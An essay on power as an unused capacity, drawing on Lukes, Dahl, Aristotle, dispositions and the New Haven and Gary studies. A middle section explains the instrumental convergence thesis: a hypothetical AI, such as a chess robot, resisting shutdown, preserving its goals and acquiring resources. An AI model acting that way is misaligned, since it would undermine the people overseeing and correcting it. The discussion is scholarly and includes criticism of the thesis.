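# Power as a capacity that exists whether or not it is used

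## Having a power, using it, and what it rests on

Power, in the most general sense used by philosophers and social scientists, is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. The agent may be a person, a body such as a firm or a state whose members can act together, or, in recent writing, software that acts on its own. An agent can have this ability without using it. A judge asleep at home still has the power to send people to prison, and a country at peace may have the power to invade its neighbour. Most people would readily accept this, yet it has caused a good deal of trouble in the study of who runs cities, in the theory of political freedom, and lately in arguments about whether AI systems will try to gain power over people.

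Writers have never agreed on one definition of power. The social theorist Steven Lukes, in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), starts from John Locke's definition of power as being "able to make, or able to receive, any change", and adds the ability to resist change. This broad definition covers a fire's power to burn wood. Lukes narrows it for people and groups to the ability to bring about significant effects, whether by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse.

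### Power to and power over

Much of political science has used a narrower concept, power over other people. The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. The power to do something, by contrast, does not require a second person. For example, a strong swimmer has the power to cross a river even when alone.

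Lukes treats power over people as one kind of power to do things, the ability to have others in one's power by constraining their choices. He finds the same distinction in Spinoza, who uses *potentia* for the power of anything in nature to exist and act, and *potestas* for having someone else in one's power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg instead hold that "power to" and "power over" have fundamentally different meanings and that a single account of both is a mistake.

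The dispute matters because, if Lukes is right that a landlord's power over a tenant is simply one of the things the landlord is able to do, that power can exist unused, like the swimmer's. That seems correct, but it leaves open whether power over people has further features, perhaps moral ones, that the power to swim lacks. Lacking power is also a different misfortune from being under someone's power, as the political philosopher Peter Morriss argues in a passage that Lukes discusses. A person may be unable to meet her own needs even if nobody in particular has power over her.

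### Dispositions

A disposition is a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions, so a thing can have one even if those conditions never arise. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, and a lump of sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if it got wet. Philosophers usually call the dropping or wetting the stimulus, and the breaking or dissolving the manifestation.

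The traditional account, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions traces to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s, ties each disposition to a conditional. Calling a vase fragile, for example, implies that it would crack or shatter if dropped or knocked. It is hard to specify the conditional exactly. The current entry counts shattering and cracking as clear manifestations of fragility and asks whether splintering is one too. Nobody takes this uncertainty as a reason to doubt that glasses are fragile, and it seems reasonable to tolerate the same uncertainty when the property belongs to a person.

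Abilities, like dispositions, can exist without being exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes this comparison: I can be able to raise my arm while it hangs at my side, just as a glass can be fragile while it is whole. In that entry's terms, though, an ability belongs to an agent and relates the agent to an action, and a glass's fragility does not. A rational agent may also decline to act even when every external condition is in place, whereas fire put to dry wood burns it, a point that Lukes takes from Anthony Kenny, who took it from Aristotle. Some human powers do work more like the fire's. For example, if someone speaks a language you know within your hearing, you cannot choose not to understand. Writers who call social power "dispositional" mean that statements about a king's power are statements about what would happen, or what he could make happen,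 and that these can be true even when nothing is happening. They need not mean that his power is like a glass's fragility in every respect.

### The locksmith next door

Suppose a locksmith lives beside a man with an ordinary lock on his front door. She could open it in a couple of minutes, but she never has and very likely never will, because she likes him and has no reason to go in.

Her power here is her ability to open the door. She has it tonight while she watches television, just as she would while picking the lock. If the neighbour locks himself out one evening and she lets him in, she uses, or exercises, the power. She already had the ability before she helped him, and she still has it when she goes home. The neighbour now has better grounds for believing that she can open the door.

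A person's ability to pick a lock rests on her picks and tension wrench, her trained fingers, and her knowledge of how that make of lock works. What a power rests on is called its vehicle. The power and the vehicle can separate, though they occur together so often that they are easy to confuse. An accountant who has never picked a lock could be handed the same tools and still be unable to open the door.

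A locksmith on a beach two hundred miles from home, without her tools, can still open her neighbour's door in the sense that she knows how, but in another sense she plainly can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a trained tennis player, who keeps her general ability to serve when she is miles from any court but has the specific ability only when she stands at the line with a racquet and a ball. Morriss draws a very similar distinction between "ability", which is what a person can do across a range of standard circumstances, and "ableness", which is what she can do in her actual circumstances with the resources she has. Lukes finds this usage rather artificial, but the distinction is real enough, and a fair number of arguments about who is powerful turn out to be between one person talking about ability and another talking about ableness.

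Finally, the locksmith's power is different from luck. If she wants the door open one morning and finds it already open, she gets what she wanted without using her skill. She does have the power to open it, but her success that morning is no evidence of that. Luck can also play a part when a person does act. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six only in the sense that he did so, since he had no control over the result. The philosopher Alfred Mele reserves the term "intentional ability" for cases where the agent has some such control.

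An observer might measure the locksmith's power by counting the doors she has opened or the tools in her bag. Lukes allows that watching people exercise power gives evidence of who has it, and that counting resources gives a clue to how it is distributed. But it is a mistake to treat either kind of evidence as power itself. Someone who commits the exercise fallacy concludes that unused power is no power at all, and someone who commits the vehicle fallacy concludes that anyone with the tools is powerful.

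### The same idea in social theory

The view that social power is a capacity is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". By this definition, a man has power while he has the means, even if he never obtains the good. Hobbes lists many such means, including strength, eloquence, riches, friends and reputation, and by calling each of them "power" he blurs the line between an ability and what it rests on. He did recognize the difference, however. He writes that riches combined with generosity are power because they procure friends and servants, but that without generosity they only expose their owner to envy. He also noticed that some powers are chiefly useful for getting more power, and he compared the resulting growth to a heavy body that speeds up as it moves.

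Three more recent writers explicitly define power as a capacity. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes Pitkin, who noted in 1972 that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able", and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". The same entry lists Morriss (2002) and Lukes among those who define power as a dispositional concept. Lukes had changed his mind. In the first edition of his book, in 1974, he rejected defining power as power to do things, arguing that this hides the conflict involved when people exercise power over one another. By 2005 he described power as "a potentiality that may never be actualized" and conceded that his earlier account had covered only its exercise.

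Lukes himself sets out a serious objection, which is that knowing somebody had the power to make something happen may not help a social scientist explain why it happened. In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium sends people to sleep because of its "dormitive power". The sociologist Bruno Latour thought the notion of power was about as empty as that and proposed giving it up. Morriss begins to answer the objection by arguing that people need to know about powers for reasons other than explaining the past. He borrows Brian Barry's observation that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. An agency deciding whom to bribe cares what an official could do for it next month, and a list of what the official has already done is at best a rough guide to that. On this view, a statement about power describes what would happen if someone chose to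 act, which can be worth knowing even when it explains very little.

### Instrumental convergence

The later claim about AI and power uses three terms that need defining. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses "agent" to mean, roughly, a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else, as most people buy a train ticket in order to travel.

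The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because certain tendencies "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper that March, he gave his standard example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so to serve its goal it should try to prevent that. It should also try to get more computing time and energy, because they would help it play. This reasoning applies even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or to own things. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) extends it to almost any simple goal, with exceptions for odd cases such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

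Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave the idea its general form and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and credited Omohundro with the pioneering work. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi and one built to count the grains of sand on a beach would have unrelated goals, but both could use more computers. Bostrom thinks that even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could lead an agent to keep acquiring resources indefinitely if it could do so without giving anything up, since it could always use more of them to check that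 there really were 32. He adds that an agent may find the effort not worth making where resources are hard to get or competitors of similar strength already hold them.

Tarsney notes that the word "power" plays little part in either man's argument. Later writers used it as a heading for the whole list. Survival, resources and information all give an agent more power in Tarsney's sense, which is the ability to influence outcomes and the sense used so far for judges and locksmiths. The claim is then that agents with very different final goals would all find power useful, so many of them would try to get it before using it for anything.

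This does not require the agent to crave power. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and remarked that most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similarly ordinary example of a system that keeps its options open because that is an effective way to manage a company's supply chain.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the two halves of Bostrom's thesis, that power is useful to agents and that they would try to get it, and argues that the second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. What an agent does depends on everything it values and how much it values each thing. Thorstad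 adds that the alarming versions of the argument need a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

I think the gap he describes is real, though its size depends on the agent. Omohundro's chess robot has one goal and no scruples, so the fact that more processors would help it nearly implies that it will try to get them. For an agent with many goals, some concerning other people, the usefulness of more processors is only one consideration among several. Several researchers have tried to settle the matter with theorems about idealised agents, but their results are disputed.

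The locksmith's neighbour lends her his key one week so that she can let in a plumber, and before returning it she cuts a copy and puts it in a drawer. She could already open his door, but now she can do it in a second and without a sound. She has used one power, that of cutting keys, to get another that she has not used. A friend who finds the key and accuses her of seeking power over the neighbour might mean only that she can now get in more easily, that she cut the key in order to have that option, or that she intends to walk in one night. The key in the drawer is good evidence for the first of these and much weaker evidence for the last. The same difficulty of knowing what is being claimed when a power is not in use would arise with a chess program that takes over more processors than its games require, a company that no town council dares to cross, or a master who leaves his slave alone.

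## A builder who is not building: can a power exist while unused?

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that the Megarians, a group of Greek philosophers in the fourth century BC, held that a thing has the power to act only while it is acting. His example is a builder. On the Megarian view, a builder loses the ability to build whenever he stops working and regains it only when he starts again.

The Megarians took their name from Euclid of Megara, a companion of Socrates (not the geometer). Little evidence about them survives, so their reason for the view is uncertain. The classicist W. D. Ross guessed in 1924 that, as followers of Parmenides, they argued that a thing is what it is and therefore cannot be what it is not. Chame (2022), in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3*, reads the thesis as a debating move against Aristotle, because it uses his own technical vocabulary against him. Its inventor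 may have been Eubulides of Miletus, who quarrelled with Aristotle and was famous for puzzles such as the Liar.

The view that a power exists only while it is used has some appeal. Anyone can see that a man laying bricks is able to lay them, but nothing he does while eating shows that ability. Some twentieth-century political scientists came close to the same view by measuring power by the occasions on which people used it.

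### Aristotle's replies

Aristotle starts by saying that to be a builder is to be able to build. People acquire a craft by learning it, and they lose it by forgetting, through some accident, or with the passing of time. On the Megarian view, a builder loses his craft whenever he puts down his tools, though none of these things has happened to him, and regains it when he picks them up. Aristotle asks how he got it back, since nobody has taught him anything in the meantime. The same problem applies to the senses. If people have sight and hearing only while they are using them, they go "blind many times in the day", and deaf as well.

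A Megarian could accept that the builder keeps something during lunch, such as his trained hands and his memory of how to lay bricks, but refuse to call it a power. This would concede nearly everything Aristotle wanted. A baker at the same table would need months of instruction before he could put up a wall, and the builder needs none. That difference exists all through lunch, and people ordinarily express it by saying that only the builder can build.

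Aristotle also argues that the view rules out change. If whatever is not happening is incapable of happening, a person who is sitting is incapable of standing up. What is incapable of happening never will happen, so he will sit forever. Chame points out that this argument depends on the Greek word *adynaton*, which can mean either "incapable" or "impossible". A Megarian could reply that the seated man lacks the capacity to stand now but will have it when he stands. Aristotle thinks it is a contradiction for something to come about without the capacity to do so, but a Megarian need not agree. The argument about the builder seems stronger because it doesn't need this assumption. The Megarian still has to explain, though, why the man gains the capacity to stand and a chair never does.

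Diodorus Cronus, a slightly later philosopher whom many scholars place among the Megarians, held that something is possible only if it either is or will be true. By this standard, a builder who is not building can still build, provided that he goes back to work, but a power that nobody ever uses is ruled out. If the locksmith never opens her neighbour's door, it was never possible for her to open it. Diodorus was discussing possibility in general, not human capacities in particular. His pupil Philo disagreed, and gave the example of a log at the bottom of the sea, which can burn although the water guarantees that it never will. Philo seems right about the log, although nobody can use its capacity to burn while it stays there.

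### What would happen if he tried

If the builder still has his power to build while he is at lunch, what does that power consist in? Aristotle answers that a thing is capable of doing something if there would be nothing impossible in its actually doing it. This allows for unused powers, but it is too broad as an account of human ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whose examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. The hit shows that it was possible, but he still lacks the ability to hit the bull's-eye. Kenny also pointed out that he could pick a card that was either red or black from a pack on request, but could not pick a red one on request, even though it is possible that the card he draws will be red.

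The darts player and the card-picker both lack control over the result. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* includes control, so that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. That seems an improvement, but the definition still uses the word "can". Parietti (2015) argues in *On the Concept of Power* that many definitions in political science and philosophy explain power in terms of power, because they use "can", which means "has the power to".

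On the conditional analysis, a person S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A. G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912, and David Hume wrote something close to it in 1748, when he described liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will". The builder at lunch passes this test because he would build if he tried. The baker fails it, and so does the darts player, except on his one lucky throw.

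The "would" is essential because, in elementary logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. Friend and Kimpton-Nye explain in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023) that if fragility were a conditional of this kind, an iron pot that never came under stress would be as fragile as a porcelain vase. By the same reasoning, anyone who has never tried to play the violin would be able to play it.

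On the conditional analysis, an unused power is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions. This analysis gives the right answer about many ordinary abilities, but it has exceptions, and some of them closely resemble cases in politics.

### Finks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a safety device that detects any touch and cuts the current at once. The wire is live before anything touches it, but it would not conduct electricity into something that touched it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the event that should trigger it makes it disappear instead.

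Suppose a hostile crowd gathers in the square below a ruler's palace. His soldiers have obeyed every order so far, including orders to guard the gates, march in parades and arrest the people he names, but they would throw down their rifles and go home if he ordered them to fire on the crowd. By the conditional analysis, he already lacks the power to clear the square by force, because he would fail if he tried, even though he seems to have that power and to lose it only when he tries to use it.

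The wire carries current, and a separate device cuts it off. The ruler would be in the same position if his soldiers were willing to shoot but a rival had arranged for a false report of his death to reach the barracks as soon as he gave the order. If the soldiers are unwilling to shoot their neighbours, giving the order doesn't take away his power to make them shoot, because he never had it, however many other orders they would obey. The conditional analysis is right about him. A spectator in the square could not tell the two cases apart, because in both the soldiers obey until the order comes and then desert.

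Martin's device also works in reverse. If a dead wire is connected to a detector that switches the current on at a touch, the wire would conduct if someone touched it, so the conditional wrongly implies that it is live. An electrician would probably call the wire dead but still warn people not to touch it. An exiled general may be in a similar position if nobody obeys him today but his old regiments would join him on hearing that he had landed. It is debatable whether he already has the power to take the capital or would acquire it only by trying, but the government has reason to worry about him either way.

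### Masks, and people who cannot try

Sometimes a power remains but something blocks its effect, which philosophers call masking. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, though it would not break if someone struck it. Abilities can be masked too. J. L. Austin's example was a good golfer who misses an easy putt, and in the version in Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, a sudden gust carries the ball away. The golfer tried and failed, so it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried, but hardly anyone would conclude that he can't putt.

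A defender of the conditional can reply that the golfer keeps his general ability to hole short putts and lacks only the specific ability to hole this one in this wind. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, ask the reader to imagine trying to pick up a coin, which slips. Anyone who gives this reply has to hold that the reader was not able to pick up the coin in that situation. More generally, nobody could ever fail at something he had the specific ability to do, which is quite close to the Megarian view, at least for people who try.

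A different problem concerns people who cannot try. Keith Lehrer imagined a man offered a bowl of small red sweets who has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true of him, but he still lacks the ability because he cannot bring himself to choose. Peter van Inwagen gives a starker example of a woman in a coma, whom Vetter and Jaster call Betty. She can't raise her arm, but if she tried, she would no longer be in the coma and her arm would go up.

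A clerk might be so frightened of her employer that she cannot form the intention to refuse him anything, even though no law or guard would stop her if she did refuse. It would be odd to say that she has the power to refuse and merely leaves it unused. Yet the conditional analysis implies this, and an observer who looked only for outside obstacles would say the same.

### Repairs and what they cost

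In 1997 David Lewis proposed a repair for finks, which is to assume that the basis of the power does not disappear halfway through the test. Kadri Vihvelin applied this repair to abilities in 2004. On Vihvelin's account, a person is able to do something if she has an intrinsic property, one she has regardless of her surroundings, that meets a further condition. If she chose to do the thing and kept that property for long enough, her choice and the property would together cause her to do it, with nothing further needed from within her. The same treatment correctly counts Martin's wire as live, because the wire would conduct when touched if it kept its current.

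This works less well for the ruler, because his power to clear a square depends on what other people will do and hardly at all on anything intrinsic to him. One could widen the property to include the soldiers' loyalty and ask what would happen if they stayed loyal. But someone then has to decide whether staying loyal includes being willing to fire on the crowd, which was the point in dispute. As it stands, the repair does not help the golfer either, because the gust leaves his skill intact and the ball still misses.

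In 2008, Michael Fara proposed dropping the conditional and speaking of dispositions directly. On his account, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. The golfer can keep his disposition in the wind, just as a glass stays fragile inside its packaging. The drawback is that the account relies on the notion of a disposition without explaining it. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse dispositions, and some think the finks and masks show that no analysis is possible.

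Fara also had an answer for people who cannot try. He held that nothing has a disposition to behave a certain way in conditions it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't fall to the floor, so it has no disposition to bounce when it falls. Likewise, Betty can't try to raise her arm, so she has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Randolph Clarke objected that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on whether it is nailed to a wall. Salt sealed in an unbreakable jar would also stop being soluble, which seems plainly wrong.

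Vihvelin allows that Betty may be able to raise her arm but unable to try. When the difference doesn't matter in a conversation, people say that she can't raise it, because she lacks other dispositions that normally go with such an ability, such as forming intentions in response to her desires. Vetter and Jaster reply with the case of a woman in a coma that blocks all mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one mental state to another. She has all the dispositions needed to add 279 and 315 in her head, but there is still a good sense in which she can't do the sum. They explain that a disposition can exist even if nothing ever triggers it, whereas an agent with an ability must be able to trigger it herself. If they are right, abilities are not just a kind of disposition, and the comparison with a fragile glass helps show that a power can exist unused but doesn't fully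 explain what an ability is.

Romy Jaster later suggested that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of her view. A single missed putt or lucky dart therefore doesn't settle whether someone has the ability. But it is hard to say what proportion is high enough. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he almost always failed when he tried. Kenny thought that for some feats, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, a single performance might be enough to establish the ability.

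All these accounts, like the original conditional, link ability to what happens when a person tries, chooses or intends to act. Vetter argues that people often exercise abilities without doing any of these. She scratched her nose while thinking about a sentence, without trying or deciding to, yet it took some skill to coordinate her arm and fingers. A cyclist who wobbles on a wet road makes small corrections in the same way. Vetter concludes that "would do it if she tried" is at best a test for whether someone has an ability and does not explain what the ability is.

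A good test is enough for most questions about social power. The builder passes it because of lasting facts about him, mainly his training, and these are still true while he is at lunch. Other powers also depend on the agent's surroundings, so the result of the test varies with the surroundings one imagines. This happens even in cases that are not finkish, where testing for the power would not itself create or remove it.

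### Which circumstances stay fixed

A concert pianist spending the night in a hotel without a piano is like the tennis player far from any court. She keeps her general ability to play a Chopin study but lacks the specific ability to play it tonight. A promoter planning next season cares about the general ability, while a guest who wants music after dinner cares about the specific one. General abilities also vary in range. A pianist who can play only on her own piano, in complete silence, can use her general ability in very few places.

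A poor woman can chew and swallow as well as anyone, and she would eat caviar if she had it. In Morriss's terms, she has the ability to eat caviar but not the ableness, because she cannot afford any. A rich man with no caviar in the house cannot eat any right now, so in the strictest sense he lacks the specific ability too. But he can order some, so it is natural to credit him with the ableness. His power depends partly on his money, whether or not he ever spends it on caviar.

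In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss grants that Pansardi usefully separates the words "power" and "ability", but denies that she has shown the distinction between ability and ableness to be redundant. The political scientist Keith Dowding, who disagrees with Morriss about much else, calls the distinction important in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008). It seems worth keeping. Without it, someone could truthfully report that the poor are able to eat well, meaning only that their digestion is sound, and mislead readers into thinking that the poor can get good food.

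Which circumstances matter depends on why someone is asking. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023) quotes Morriss's remark that a man in a locked room won't care whether someone locked him in on purpose or by accident, or the wind blew the door shut. He wants to know whether he can get out, so only the state of the door matters to him. Besides practical reasons like this one, Morriss thinks people ask about power to assign blame and to judge a society. Someone judging a society on whether its members can get what they need will usually want to know about ableness. A lifeguard accused of letting a swimmer drown may reply that her boat had sunk, and her general ability to row does not rebut that defence.

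The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who can ride a bicycle but whose bicycle has been stolen. If "Jane can ride her bike" is true in one conversation and false in another, her abilities seem to depend on what other people are talking about, which is hard to believe. This problem mostly goes away once the claim includes the circumstances. Jane would ride if she had her bicycle, and she cannot ride it while the thief has it. Both facts hold whoever is talking, and the conversation determines only which of them the sentence expresses.

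Claims about ordinary dispositions need the same completion. Dowding notes that people judge the fragility of household objects at the temperatures at which they handle them, and that a scientific definition would make fragility relative to temperature. With abilities, one can hold as much or as little fixed as one likes. Suppose determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. If one holds the entire past and the laws fixed, then by a familiar argument nobody can do anything except what he actually does, so the builder at lunch cannot build. If one holds almost nothing fixed, even the baker can build, because he could learn how in a few years with a teacher. When people say what someone can do, they nearly always hold fixed something between these extremes, usually without specifying what it is.

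The claim that the ruler can clear the square is incomplete unless we specify what we are holding fixed. It is true if we assume his soldiers will be as obedient as they have been so far, but false if we account for how they would react to this order. Both the ruler and a demonstrator deciding whether to stay need to know how the soldiers would react, and the ruler may only be able to find out by giving the order.

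## A city study that counted decisions: New Haven, Gary and the exercise fallacy

A political scientist studying who has power in a city can't make people use it as a test, so he has to work from what they have already done. In the late 1950s Robert Dahl of Yale did this for New Haven, Connecticut, by finding out who had got proposals adopted there and who had stopped them. Critics have complained ever since that his method misses power that its holders had no need to use.

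### Dahl's definition and his measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl compares two people who give orders to drivers. A man on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, and they all do. Nobody would say he has power over them, since they were keeping to the right anyway. A policeman stands at a junction where most cars go straight ahead and sends them left or right instead. By Dahl's definition, only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he can change what they do.

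Dahl then turns the idea into a number. He supposes that Jones, one of his students, has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely suggests it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so his suggestions give him no power in this matter. If he threatens to fail Jones for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. Dahl labels the amount of his power M, after the German *Macht*, and finds it by subtracting one probability from the other:

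M = P(B complies if A acts) − P(B complies if A does not act)

For the threat, M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is 1 when B always does what A wants after A acts and never does so otherwise. It is 0 when A's act makes no difference, and negative when A's act makes B less likely to comply, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

Each value of M applies only to a particular act and a particular response. Dahl could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought that saying whether he or the police had more power required an arbitrary decision about how to weigh examinations against parking.

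This definition doesn't require A to act. On the first day of term, before he has threatened anybody, the professor already has an M of 0.98 over Jones's reading, and he would still have it if he never made the threat. Like the conditional analysis, M depends on what would happen if A acted.

The two probabilities are hard to find in practice. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 American senators by their influence over foreign policy and taxation between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what each senator had done for or against a bill before the vote, but hardly any record of this existed, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a senator who took no position and guessed which side would win would come out at the top of the ranking, although he influenced nobody. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The method can also miss real influence, because a senator might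 be so feared that his colleagues never introduced the bills he disliked, leaving no votes to count. Voting records therefore could not fully measure what senators were able to do, which was the subject of Dahl's definition.

### Whose proposals won in New Haven

Dahl studied New Haven with opponents in mind. Two much-discussed books had argued that small elites ran American life, as Lukes recounts in *Power* (2005). Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta (1953) described a group of leaders who controlled policy and kept most issues out of public discussion. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that some men held positions from which they could make decisions of great consequence, and that whether they made those decisions mattered less than holding the positions. Dahl thought the evidence was thin. Hunter had ranked Atlanta's leaders partly by asking which of them people would choose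 to decide on an unspecified project, so Hunter could not tell whether the same men led on taxes, schools and new industry.

Dahl set out a stricter test in 1958. To show that an elite ruled, a researcher had to identify the group, collect important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and find that it regularly got its way. Dahl also worried that belief in a hidden elite could survive any evidence. If the visible leaders turned out not to rule, a believer could suppose that other people controlled them, and that others controlled those people in turn. The worry was reasonable, and anyone who claims that somebody has a great deal of unused power should be able to answer it.

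New Haven had honest elections and great inequality. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. In *Who Governs?* (1961) Dahl asked whether people with such resources also ran the city. He chose three kinds of issue: urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review in *The New Leader*, he used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone involved in decisions on these issues from 1955 to 1959. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal.

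Few people passed this test, and the most influential people differed from one issue to another. Mayor Richard Lee came closest to leading on every issue, at the centre of what Dahl called a "grand coalition of coalitions". According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of the study, Dahl found that companies could often block proposals that threatened their economic interests but seldom started anything. Dahl also considered whether a secret group of wealthy men stood behind the mayor, but none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at one, and several years of investigation found no sign of one. He concluded that an elite no longer ruled New Haven, though he did not think the people ruled it in the strict democratic sense either. Money, social standing, popularity and public office all gave some influence, and people with a lot of one often had little of another.

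In *Power in New Haven* (1972), Peter Morriss doubted that successful proposals were a good guide to power. He mentions the British MP Sydney Silverman, whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to save it. Silverman successfully initiated a policy but lacked the power to get it through on his own. Morriss also quotes an account of New Haven in the mid-1960s, when the redevelopment of the city centre seemed likely to fail until Lee persuaded the department store Macy's to open a branch. Macy's could probably have stopped the scheme by staying away, but a count of proposals and vetoes would leave it out, because it neither proposed the scheme nor vetoed it.

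The choice of issues causes a similar problem, because Dahl could not count decisions about grievances that had not yet reached the city's agenda. Morriss quotes a critic who could find no Black decision-maker in Dahl's account of 1950 to 1957, and adds that most of the important issues of the early 1960s concerned the treatment of Black residents.

### The exercise fallacy

Researchers commit the exercise fallacy when they find that a group has rarely won, or has rarely tried, and infer that it has little power. Parietti credits the label to Morriss, whose *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* first appeared in 1987. Anthony Kenny had identified the error earlier, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), where he distinguished a power from its exercise and from its vehicle, and criticised philosophers who reduce it to either. One of them was David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that the distinction between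 a power and its exercise had no foundation. Morriss applied Kenny's criticism to political science.

Dahl may not have committed the fallacy. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the political scientist David Baldwin argues that the critics confused Dahl's definition with one way of applying it, and that initiating and vetoing proposals was only one of six measures Dahl used in New Haven. Dahl also knew that people leave influence unused, and he called the result "slack" in the political system. Besides, "Who governs?" is a question about what people do, so it can be true that New Haven's businessmen did not govern the city even if they could have.

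The New Haven evidence can't establish that people in commanding positions lacked the power to govern. Anyone using the study against Mills needed to show this, because he had said from the start that such people might not make the decisions.

Defenders of Dahl were right to point out the opposite mistake, which is to equate potential power with actual power. The review *Democracy's Power Structure* calls this perhaps the most common error in the field, one that conspiracy theorists make when they single out bankers as the real rulers. A banker who could ruin the mayor but takes no interest in local politics is not secretly running the city.

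### Thirteen years of smoke

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that Dahl had overlooked people who use power to keep a matter from coming up for decision. A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, they called it a mistake to assume that power can be observed only where people make decisions. A convincing case was harder to produce, since there is usually little to see when nothing happens. Matthew Crenson offered one in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971).

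Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and both had very dirty air in the 1940s. East Chicago passed an ordinance to control it in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas Gary depended on one, U.S. Steel, which had built the city from 1906 onwards. Crenson concluded that for years the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from being raised. Local politicians expected it to dislike a pollution law and did not want to find out what it would do. The company itself did very little. Its executives would agree with campaigners that the smoke was terrible and then neither help nor oppose them. One campaigner regretted the lack of a fight, which might have got something done.

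The comparison covers only two cities, and they differed in other ways. Gary had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law, and Crenson thought this mattered too. He also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. That makes his account of Gary more believable, though those cities may also have needed the jobs that industry provided.

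Dahl's measure gives a strange result in a case like this. Suppose the probability that Gary's council leaves the smoke unregulated is 0.98 if U.S. Steel objects to a law and 0.95 if it keeps quiet, so the company's M is only 0.03. Suppose also that a smaller firm in another town can raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 by lobbying hard, which gives it an M of 0.3. The smaller firm comes out ten times as powerful as a company that hardly needs to speak. This happens because the council's behavior when U.S. Steel keeps quiet is a poor guide to how it would behave if it had nothing to fear from the company.

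In 1937 Carl Friedrich had described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust what they do to how they expect someone else to respond. According to Baldwin, Dahl changed his definition in 1976 to better account for this, following a book by his student Jack Nagel. Under the new definition, A has power over B if A's preferences lead to a change in what B does. Applying it to Gary means comparing what the council does when U.S. Steel dislikes a pollution law with what it would do if the company didn't mind one. If the council would have acted in 1949 had there been no objection to fear, the company had power over the outcome, even if it did nothing.

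Dahl had already reasoned in much this way about voters. In *Who Governs?* he argued that most citizens had a moderate amount of indirect influence, because elected leaders kept citizens' "real or imagined preferences" in mind when choosing policies. A mayor can also keep a steel company's preferences in mind, so the company can have indirect influence too.

### Unused, or used in silence?

Drivers slow down when they see a police car parked beside the road, even if the officer inside is asleep. They slow down because he has the power to fine them, though he isn't using it. He also has the power to slow traffic, and he is using that power only if he parked there for that purpose.

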